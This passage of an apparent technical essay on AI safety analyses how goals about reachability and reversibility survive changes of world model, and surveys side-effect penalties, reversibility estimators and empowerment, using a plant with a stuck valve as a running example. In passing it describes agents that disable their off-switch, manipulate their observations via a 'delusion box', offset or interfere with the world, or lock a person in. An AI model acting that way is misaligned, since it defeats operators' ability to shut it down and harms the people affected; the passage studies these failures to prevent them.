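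A more basic difficulty is that a detailed enough model rarely rules anything out. If vibration frees a stuck valve with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, safety is reachable from the stuck state and AG EF safe is true. No realistic set of logs would be enough to distinguish this model from one in which the valve never comes free, where the goal fails. Conversely, if the detailed model includes even a tiny chance of irreparable damage, AG EF safe is false for every plant, however well built.

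Replacing "possible" with "likely enough" requires a probability threshold with a time limit. Without the limit, the threshold doesn't work, because the valve eventually comes free and an operator who keeps steering forever will reach safety with probability 1. Within a thousand steps, the chance of reaching safety is about one in a million, so the stuck state fails any reasonable test.

"Always" also needs a threshold, because it covers every state the plant could reach, including very improbable ones. A usable goal might be that, with probability at least 0.99, the plant spends the next year only in states from which the operator can reach safety within a thousand steps with probability at least 0.95. The plant with the trap fails this, since it gets stuck with probability 0.1. A single threshold on the chance of reaching safety from the start could miss the problem, because that chance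 is 0.9, and someone might accept it without realising that one plant in ten cannot shut down.

The old goal contains none of these numbers. In the old plant, the chance that steering succeeds is 1, so every threshold gives the same result there. The agent can't work out from its old model which threshold the operator would have wanted, so someone has to choose one when the new model replaces the old one.

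### Percepts and learned models

An agent could avoid translation by defining its utility on its observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc mentions this option but rejects it because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal only stands in for those effects. The agent may therefore learn to manipulate the signal. A utility on observations also can't capture goals about what remains possible. An operator who waits gets the same observations in both plants, so the utility has to rate the two outcomes alike.

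In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) defines utility in terms of a model that the agent learns. The agent chooses the model that best explains its history, giving shorter models a higher prior probability, and computes utility from the model's internal states. Because the designer does not know these states in advance, the designer describes what matters, for example by a person's name, address and photograph, and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that fits the description. Hibbard notes that the search may find nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning, and that what fits the description may change as learning continues.

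Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. He uses a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which a "delusion box" lets an agent set its own observations. An agent whose utility depends on its observations has a reason to use the box. One of Hibbard's example agents instead gets utility for matching an environment variable that it can't observe and has to infer from two that it can observe. Using the box would hide those two variables and make its guesses worse, so it doesn't use it.

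Hibbard computes the utility from a model, so his approach could use a formula that the agent evaluates on the model's transitions, although his own examples use only single variables. The result would also depend on which model the agent selects. If the operator has only ever waited, both models of the plant explain the history equally well, and the preference for short models favours the one without the trap, which needs fewer states. The agent then finds AG EF safe true in that model and rejects the model only after steering fails. An agent that keeps a probability distribution over several models, as de Blanc suggests, would give the trap some weight from the beginning.

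AI alignment researchers on internet forums use the term *ontology identification* for finding the parts of a learned model that correspond to what a goal mentions. The related *pointers problem* is that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, which observations alone may not determine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an ontological crisis as the discovery that objects we value are absent from better models. When a goal is about what remains possible, the new model can keep every object and still lose something the goal depends on. The new model of the plant still contains the valve, the operator and the safe condition, and is missing only a transition between states.

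*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter map. It describes an ontology as a function that gives each item in a common set a list of feature values. A linear ontology translation must recover the old values exactly, as weighted sums of the new ones. Unlike de Blanc's search, this method can fail outright, so the agent would at least learn that no such translation exists.

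### Models that keep only the values

Some agents learn models that do not predict observations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to model what its planning requires. Planning methods repeatedly apply an update called the *Bellman operator*. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the updated value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

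To apply this to the plant, we can compare the model with the trap to a false model that differs only in that steering from the "stuck" state leads to safety.

1. If the set of policies contains only "always wait", the models are value equivalent for every set of functions, because they differ only in what steering does.
2. If it also contains "always steer", they are still value equivalent as long as every function gives the stuck and safe states the same number. This could happen if the agent's only task is to avoid explosions and a plant with a stuck valve never explodes.
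3. Now add the function that is 1 in the safe state and 0 elsewhere. With no immediate reward, "always steer" gives the stuck state the updated value 0 in the true model and γ in the false one.

A single extra function exposes the trap, but the designer has to include it before the agent learns its model. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models can only shrink as the sets of policies and functions grow. If the rewards are known, one policy per action and as many linearly independent functions as there are states (for this plant, two policies and four functions) rule out every model but the true one. Designers usually want to stop well short of this because value-equivalent models can outperform ordinary ones of the same capacity by ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports.

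Grimm and colleagues count MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, among the successes of this principle. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then used the learned models to estimate the value of various policies. The estimates were worse for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero can still play well because its search favours moves that its learned policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves. This does not make the model accurate about an emergency shutdown that the agent has never needed.

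MuZero's compiled values can also go out of date, because it stores value estimates with its past experience and learns from them later. According to *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), when a reward changes in one part of the environment, the stored values for other parts stay the same.

Some of these models have no branches on which to evaluate a formula. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that a deterministic model can be enough for correct single-step decisions in a stochastic environment. In the plant, such a model could represent steering as a single outcome with a value of 0.9 times that of a successful shutdown. That value is correct for deciding whether to steer, but the model has no separate stuck state from which to check whether safety is reachable.

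### Testing the actions that nobody took

Evaluating a formula in a learned model gives a correct answer only if the model predicts the effects of actions that the agent has not taken. Ordinary training does little to ensure this. As *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out, training scores a model on the recorded action, while planning compares several candidate actions. A model that hardly responds to the action can still predict recorded data well by continuing whatever is already happening in the scene.

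Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured this for simulated robots by changing an action slightly and comparing the resulting change in the model's prediction with the true change. They retrained only the part of an existing model that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions each time. One version learned from an expert's demonstrations and another from the same kind of data with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted states about equally well, but the version trained with noise was about 16 per cent more accurate on the effects of changed actions when pushing a cube, and about 48 per cent more accurate when inserting a peg. The test requires resetting the world to exactly the same state before trying a different action, so it works only in simulation.

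Robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which can bias a model towards predicting success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and recorded how often 12 configurations of world models predicted failure. After further training on a particular robot, one small model, DreamDojo-2B, predicted the task's completion in 92 per cent of ordinary cases, up from 14 per cent, but its score for preserving failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent. The larger version's score for preserving failures was only 12.8 per cent both before and after. Other AI models did the scoring and agreed with human annotators more than 85 per cent of the time, so there is some uncertainty, but hardly enough to explain a drop by half. An agent that used such a model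 to look for traps would miss some of them, because the model would predict success for escapes that would fail.

World models can also misjudge where success turns into failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with reference simulations and a real robot. For the simulated tasks, it used pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate drops from one scene to the other. In one of the two simulators, 95.2 per cent of the models' responses understated the size of the change. Even the model that best tracked the policies' overall success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which they failed. To keep a margin from failure, a planner needs to know where it begins.

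*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. It reports that its video model faithfully follows erroneous and entirely new action sequences. It supports this with example videos, which can show that a model sometimes predicts failures correctly but not how often.

Even perfect predictions for every action don't determine what would have happened in a particular case had the agent acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers this question. Suppose one action gives the outcome U, a hidden random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other action gives U in one world and 1 − U in another. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. But after an outcome of 0.2, the other action would have given 0.2 in the first world and 0.8 in the second.

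The paper's remedy is to take the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. On four simulators, the corrected predictions explained 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true alternatives, up from 38–46 per cent. The remedy works when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. The paper gives worn actuators that weaken the command as an exception, and a stuck valve is an extreme case. After waiting and reading "risky", the agent would add the average benefit of steering to every plant, including the one that steering cannot help.

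Another proposal would build in an assumption about what is possible. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) trains video models so that performing an action and then its inverse restores the original scene. In mathematics, every operation in a group has an inverse. This requirement is sensible for turning a camera left and then right, but a model that satisfied it for every action could not contain a trap, because every step could be undone. In the one-way house, such a model would predict that the robot can always leave the vault.

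## Measuring reversibility and lost reachability

An agent whose world model contains traps will avoid them only if its goal gives it a reason to. In reinforcement learning, most attempts to build this into a goal began with the *side effects problem*. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its way, and no designer can list everything it should leave intact. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on closing off possibilities. All the penalties below are modal rewards in Skalse and Abate's sense, so the agent has to recompute them for each new environment.

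### Counting the states that drop out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with a measure of how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the shortest route to y takes three steps and always succeeds, R is γᵣ³. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, the length of the route doesn't affect R, which is then the highest probability of ever reaching y.

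Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could still return to its starting state. Such a test gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead compares the current state sₜ with a *baseline* state s′ₜ and averages the loss over all states s in the set S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Because of the maximum with 0, newly reachable states don't make up for lost ones. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where the designer chooses β. A large reward for making an omelette can then outweigh losing the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh breaking it.

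### What to compare the current state with

Each obvious choice of baseline gives the agent a bad incentive somewhere.

- *Starting state*: the world also changes without the agent. In a small test world called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, states with the dish intact are out of reach, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.
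- *Inaction*: this is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to take the sushi. But suppose that the belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.
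- *Stepwise inaction*: this is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. Each effect now counts once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. However, an agent that drops a vase from a tall building has caused no damage yet, and when the vase lands, its breaking is already part of the baseline. The penalty therefore has to compare what would happen later from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more.

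In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines on grid worlds with a simple learning agent, averaging over 20 runs. They rescaled a performance score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. Relative reachability scored 0 on Sushi with the starting state as baseline, and 0 on the vase task with the inaction baseline and γᵣ = 0.99. With the stepwise baseline, it did well on both. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to a place where it could still move the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state scored 0 there with every baseline, because both pushes made that state unreachable. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

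The team chose β separately for each case, using the performance score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show that a good setting exists, but a designer without such a score would need another way to find it.

Stepwise inaction has problems of its own. Doing nothing in a car on a winding road leads to a crash at almost any moment, so an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave another example and recommended the inaction baseline instead. An agent has to open the door of a house to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting. The paper suggests preventing undesirable offsetting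 through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact instead of for lifting it.

Interference, too, is a fault only for some goals. If the goal is AG EF safe, the agent should keep a valve from jamming even if it would have jammed by itself, but an inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for letting it jam.

### The plant with a trap

The second model of the trap pair has four states: start, risky, stuck and safe. To compute relative reachability, we need an action that causes the loss. Suppose the operator chooses between the two steps out of "start". A slow start leads to the ordinary risky state, and a fast start jams the valve, although the operator doesn't know this. If the operator does nothing, the plant starts slowly, so the baseline after one step is "risky". With γᵣ = 1, the reachabilities are:

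| | start | risky | stuck | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "risky" (baseline) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From "stuck" (after a fast start) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss is 2 out of 4 states, so d = 0.5. With γᵣ = 0.9, the safe state counts for 0.9 because it is one step away, so d = 0.475.

Suppose the agent identifies states by their instrument readings. "Risky" and "stuck" have the same readings, so its model has only three states. A fast start and a slow start lead to the same state in this model, so the current state is the same as the baseline. Every difference in the sum is then 0, and d = 0 for any γᵣ.

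Experience with failed shutdowns would not fix this. The agent would learn that shutting down from "risky" works with some probability p, but it would still find no difference between the two starts. With γᵣ = 1, it would also conclude that safety is fully reachable whenever p is above 0, since an operator could keep trying.

This measure penalizes shutting down a sound plant. If the plant is now safe and the baseline is still "risky", the risky state is out of reach, so d = 1/4 in the full model and 1/3 in the merged one. An agent with the merged model is therefore penalized for shutting the plant down but not for jamming its valve.

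### Auxiliary goals

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in all but very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a list of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total that the agent could collect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an action by

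Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a factor λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The designer supplies the auxiliary rewards and λ, and the agent can learn the Qᵢ by trial and error.

The absolute value also penalizes the agent for becoming better able to pursue an auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues chose it to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it.

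Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards. The unwanted behaviours were wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model avoided all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline disabled the switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and an absolute difference, so the comparison is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals.

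A model-free version disabled the off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is running, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. Because Qᵢ assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1, even though being shut down would be worth almost nothing.

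Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states. They used one auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and counted damage to green cell patterns that the task reward ignored. The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without any penalty:

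| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | higher than PPO | 28 per cent |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75 per cent |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63 per cent |
| Build patterns, random new cells | 111 per cent of PPO's | 39 per cent |

In a separate series of runs on the easy task, the agent with the auxiliary reward caused just over half the side effects of PPO, so the first figure probably overstates the improvement. The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on. Agents trained with a crude penalty on any change from the starting state did less damage than those with the auxiliary reward on the three tasks without random new cells, but they earned less reward. On the fourth task they usually earned none. With a large enough λ, the agent with the auxiliary reward stopped moving.

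### A reward for later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure in 2020 from a simple idea, that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent's current task is followed by an unknown one, which starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. Task i is to reach a goal state gᵢ and has probability F(i). In the paper, all states are equally likely goals. The extra reward in state s is

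β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ to the power of the number of steps to gᵢ. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. This average of best achievable values over unknown future wants is close to the economist David Kreps's representation of a taste for flexibility. If the only possible later task is to return to the starting state, the formula reduces to the older reward for reversibility.

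The reward by itself leads to interference, for example in a world with two states. By default, this world moves irreversibly from x₀ to x₁, but the agent can prevent the move.

1. In x₀ both later tasks are possible, and the extra reward per step is proportional to F(0) + γF(1).
2. In x₁ only the second is possible, and the extra reward is proportional to F(1).
3. The agent therefore gains by preventing the change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), which is always the case if the two tasks are equally likely.

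To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that starts from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The real agent gets credit for a later task only when both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from tasks that would have been impossible anyway. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, and they prove that doing nothing then maximizes the extra reward.

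The proof does not cover random environments. Suppose a person enters the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens and should not break the vase when it doesn't, so it has to know which case it is in. Krakovna and colleagues propose holding fixed the random numbers that drive the environment, but don't see how to do this outside a simulator. The timing pair raises the same difficulty.

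In grid worlds, an exact version of the method with the reference agent caused no side effects or interference wherever it could run. The reward for reversibility failed in every world where the task required an irreversible step. In the largest world, with three boxes to push and three coins to collect, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural approximation left 1.04 boxes per episode in irrecoverable positions, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. The designers no longer needed a hidden score to set β and instead took the highest value that still let the agent do its task.

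### Learning what cannot be undone

All these methods need either a model or a set of learned value functions. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) instead estimate reversibility from the order of events. They define the *degree of reversibility* of an action as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state in which the agent took it. To approximate it, they train a network to predict which of two observations from past runs came first, with each pair shown in random order. If the network assigns a high probability to x coming before x′, the step from x to x′ is probably hard to undo.

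By their main theorem, the estimated chance of seeing the old state after the new one is at least half the probability that the agent's current policy returns. An estimate near 0 therefore means that this policy rarely goes back, though the agent may still be able to. A second result relates the estimate to what the agent could undo, provided it sometimes acts at random. If each action has probability at least ρ in every state, an action that some policy can undo with certainty within K steps has an estimate of at least ρᴷ/2. This bound quickly becomes too small to be useful as K grows. One push in the puzzle game Sokoban takes 17 moves to undo, and for an agent with four actions that explores at random one time in ten, the bound is below 10⁻²⁷.

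The method did better in experiments than the bound suggests. One version penalises steps that seem irreversible. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level unsolvable, an agent with this penalty consistently solved all of 1,000 levels, and its estimates closely matched the truth. Another version rejects such actions outright. It seemed able to keep a pole balanced indefinitely, in runs of up to 50,000 steps, while choosing randomly among the remaining actions. The best score of a strong conventional agent was 2,801. In a task where walking on grass spoiled it, an agent with this filter spoiled no grass throughout training, though it learned more slowly. The results depend on the threshold, because one that is too strict stops the agent from learning its task.

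In the plant, the estimate comes from readings, so it cannot detect the trap. "Start" always comes before "risky", whether or not the valve is jammed, so a fast start and a slow one get the same score. "Risky" always comes before "safe", so the filter would reject the shutdown.

### Undoing actions instead of avoiding them

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a reversibility classifier so that a robot can tell when it needs a person to rescue it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed time window and single threshold of the 2021 method. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the Qᵢ with the scores of several overseers, and adjusts λ after each observed failure.

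Much recent work concerns language-model agents that edit files, send messages and make bookings. For these agents, people can write down which actions are reversible instead of computing it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what the agent could restore or compensate for afterwards, and by default asks before running anything in the upper three. It treats severity separately. In *POLAR* (2026), a call with an exact inverse scores its full weight, a call that allows only compensation scores that weight reduced by the loss, and an irreversible call scores 0. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates whether the data can be restored from whether the consequences can be taken back. For example, deleting a message does not make the people who read it forget it.

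Such a classification is a small world model, and it can have the same fault as the merged plant. A file edit is recoverable only if the system keeps copies, and *Can You Undo It?* leaves that to whoever deploys the agent. If the backup has silently failed, the edit looks the same as any other.

*Planarian* (2026) directly changes what is possible. It saves the state of an agent's environment so that the agent can try several plans and recover from unwanted changes. This adds steps back to earlier states, whereas a penalty only discourages the agent from leaving them.

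*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents and drops the comparison of states. A group remains reversible as long as some authorised intervention would keep the probability of a forbidden effect below a set limit while preserving a minimum level of useful service. In the paper's logistics example, this means stopping dispatches into a closed region without stopping deliveries elsewhere. The definition uses probabilities over a fixed period, so it has the threshold and time limit that a usable version of AG EF safe needs.

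### Doors that ought to close

Few people want every state to stay reachable. An agent that permanently removes a computer virus makes every infected state unreachable, and relative reachability counts each of those states as a loss. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to others, and that an agent need not avoid side effects that everyone likes.

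Part of the answer is that the task reward can outweigh the penalty for closures the task requires, as with the eggs. But the agent will still avoid beneficial closures that the designer forgot to reward, for the same reason that it avoids breaking vases.

Another reply is to replace the factor 1/|S| with a weight for each state, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback. In the four-state plant, if all the weight is on "safe", jamming the valve gets a penalty of 1 and shutting down gets 0, as the operator would wish. But the designer then has to say what matters, which the general penalty was meant to avoid. Weights also cannot separate the two risky states once the three-state model has merged them, so jamming the valve still has a penalty of 0 in that model, whatever the weight on "safe".

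Equal weights are hard to defend in any case, because they depend on how finely the model divides the world. Suppose we split the safe state into ten states with the same label, each reachable from the others. The new model is bisimilar to the old one, so every CTL goal has the same truth value in both. But jamming the valve now loses 11 of 13 states, so d rises from 0.5 to 0.85. An agent should therefore merge bisimilar states before it counts, but not states that merely look alike, because merging those hid the trap.

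Auxiliary goals avoid the counting problem if their rewards depend only on labels, since the best achievable totals are then the same in bisimilar models. They also offer a reply to the objection. Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, and concluded that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking equipment, for example, hinders almost any later goal, including the one the designers meant to specify. But this argument supports preserving options in general and does not identify which ones should be removed. Another problem is that the absolute value penalizes the agent for useful improvements too. In the merged plant, both starts lead to the same state and therefore have the same Qᵢ, so the penalty for jamming the valve is again 0.

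*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a different objection, that future tasks and attainable utility protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks a resident in a room and keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before. With γᵣ = 1, its loss of reachability is 0, although the resident can no longer leave.

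## Empowerment and the model it is computed in

If a robot locks a resident in a room, the resident can no longer affect where they will be in an hour. To detect this loss, we need to measure what a person's own actions can bring about. *Empowerment* is the best-known such measure, and we can compute it for any person or machine in a model. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 while looking for a general drive that could guide an organism when evolution has not supplied a more specific one. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, gives sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account as examples of things that increase options. Unlike attainable utility preservation, empowerment needs no list of goals or auxiliary rewards.

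### Actions as signals

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions go in, and the state of the world some steps later comes out. For an agent in state s, the n-step empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and S′ is the state after the last action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on such sequences.

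The *mutual information* between the actions and the final state is I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A). The entropy H(S′) is an onlooker's uncertainty about the final state, in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and log₂ N bits for N equally likely outcomes. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker learns which actions the agent took. If the resident's door is locked, the actions make no difference to the final state and the mutual information is 0. If the resident can walk to any of four rooms and chooses each equally often, the mutual information is 2 bits.

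Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. A resident who always walks to the kitchen would score 0 even if every room were open to them. Taking the maximum over action distributions removes this dependence and gives the channel's *capacity*. The maximising distribution is used only to calculate what the agent could do, so an agent that seeks high empowerment need not act at random.

If every action sequence has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of final states that the agent can reach and tell apart. With chance outcomes, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, recommend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

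1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, compute D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summing over the final states s′. This measures how much the outcomes of a differ from the average outcome p(s′).
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power D(a), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of D(a), weighted by these probabilities, stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

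The number of sequences grows exponentially with n. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps.

### Four values for one fork

Suppose a driver at the fork can press b to go north, press c to go south, or do nothing. Pressing the letter for a closed road has no effect. At the open junction, the three actions have three different outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At the closed junction, a driver who knows that only the north road is open can either go north or stay at the fork, so empowerment is 1 bit.

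A driver who doesn't know which road is open has less control. Suppose each road is the open one with probability ½, and the driver observes only whether the trip ends at "north", "south" or "fork".

1. Give each action the probability ⅓. The outcome is then "north" with probability 1/6, "south" with probability 1/6 and "fork" with probability 2/3.
2. Pressing b leads to "north" or "fork" with probability ½ each, so D(b) = ½ log₂ (½ ÷ 1/6) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ 2/3) = ½ log₂ 3 + ½ log₂ ¾ = log₂ 1.5.
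3. By symmetry, D(c) is also log₂ 1.5.
4. Doing nothing always leads to "fork", so its D is log₂ (1 ÷ 2/3), which is log₂ 1.5 again.
5. The three values are equal, so the algorithm leaves the probabilities as they are. Empowerment is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues treat what the agent knows as the *context* of the calculation, and prove that more context never lowers average empowerment. They also point out that an agent can know no more about the current state than it can learn from its own history of actions and readings.

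Empowerment computed from the history is the same in any two models that match on all policies, because it depends only on the probabilities of readings given actions. Empowerment computed from the state can differ. In a third version of the fork, nobody closes a road in advance. The driver's first press works with probability ½, and if it fails, only the other road is open from then on. This version gives the same data as the closed junction under every policy, but even a driver who knows its complete state has only 0.58 bits of empowerment, because which road is open has not been settled yet.

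The order of the models changes if we count the complete state as the outcome, including which roads are open. In the third version, a failed press on b, a failed press on c and doing nothing then lead to three different states, so the driver can always work out the action from the outcome.

| Situation at the fork | Outcome is the place only | Outcome is the complete state |
|---|---|---|
| Both roads open | 1.58 | 1.58 |
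| One road closed, driver knows which | 1 | 1 |
| One road closed, driver doesn't know which | 0.58 | 1 |
| First press decides which road is open | 0.58 | 1.58 |

These calculations fix the actions in advance, as do those of Klyubin and colleagues, who call such sequences "open-loop". A policy that reacts to what happens on the way can have more influence. Suppose the driver is still at home, a barrier will be visible on arrival, and the outcome is again only the place. Two-step empowerment at the closed junction is 0.58 bits with a fixed sequence of actions. A driver who can wait to see the barrier can choose between "take whichever road is open" and "stay at the fork", which gives 1 bit.

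Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases and to require much more computation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) includes feedback by replacing mutual information with *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far contribute to the next state.

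### Control over a shipwreck

In the trap pair, the operator can again wait or steer, and one valve in ten is stuck. If the outcome is the instrument reading, the model with the trap has these values:

| State | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.76 |
| Risky, valve works | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment therefore distinguishes the ordinary risky state from the trap if it is calculated from the true state. An operator who has only the readings and has learned that steering works nine times in ten would compute 0.76 bits in both states, and one who believes the model without the trap would compute 1 bit in both.

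Nobody can leave the safe state in the last row, so it has no more empowerment than the trap. An agent that only maximised empowerment would therefore keep the plant risky forever. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment-maximising agent won't seek out a goal state that has low empowerment.

In the timing pair, every risky state has 1 bit of empowerment, because waiting leaves the reading at "risky" and steering changes it. In the late model, steering leads to "safe" or "aground" by chance, but the reading still shows whether the crew steered. In the early model, a crew with a sound cable chooses between "risky" and "safe", and a crew with a broken cable chooses between "risky" and "aground". Both crews have 1 bit, although only the first can still reach safety, because empowerment measures how much the crew controls the reading, regardless of whether the outcomes are good.

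### Sensors, horizons and detail

Suppose the ship's log also records which of sixteen rocks the ship hits, and a crew with a broken cable can choose the rock by shifting the ballast. That crew can bring about seventeen outcomes, so its empowerment is about 4.09 bits, compared with 1 bit for the crew that can save its ship. If the rock were random, recording it wouldn't change the crew's empowerment, because the crew's actions wouldn't determine which rock the ship hits.

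Splitting the safe state into ten raised the relative reachability penalty. It raises empowerment only if the operator can choose among the ten and the designer counts them separately.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's early experiments illustrate how strongly empowerment depends on what the agent can observe. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, every position has the same empowerment. If it can also sense the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same place now leave the box in different positions. A box that the agent can't push lowers the empowerment of nearby positions, whether or not the agent can sense it, because it blocks movement. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer explicitly selects, with a matrix, which parts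 of the future state the agent seeks to control.

Empowerment depends as much on the horizon n. Salge and colleagues compute five-step empowerment for an agent that can move in four directions or stay still in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The values range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a hundred steps, the agent could reach any cell of the maze from any other, so every cell has log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and empowerment no longer favours any of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do and know everything have no reason to prefer one state to another.

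With a horizon of one step, the plant's starting state and stuck state both have an empowerment of 0. Detecting a trap that takes several steps to spring, like the phone whose data become corrupt, requires an even longer horizon. Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment jumps once a change in the environment comes within the horizon. Until then, the change has no effect on empowerment.

### Empowering somebody else

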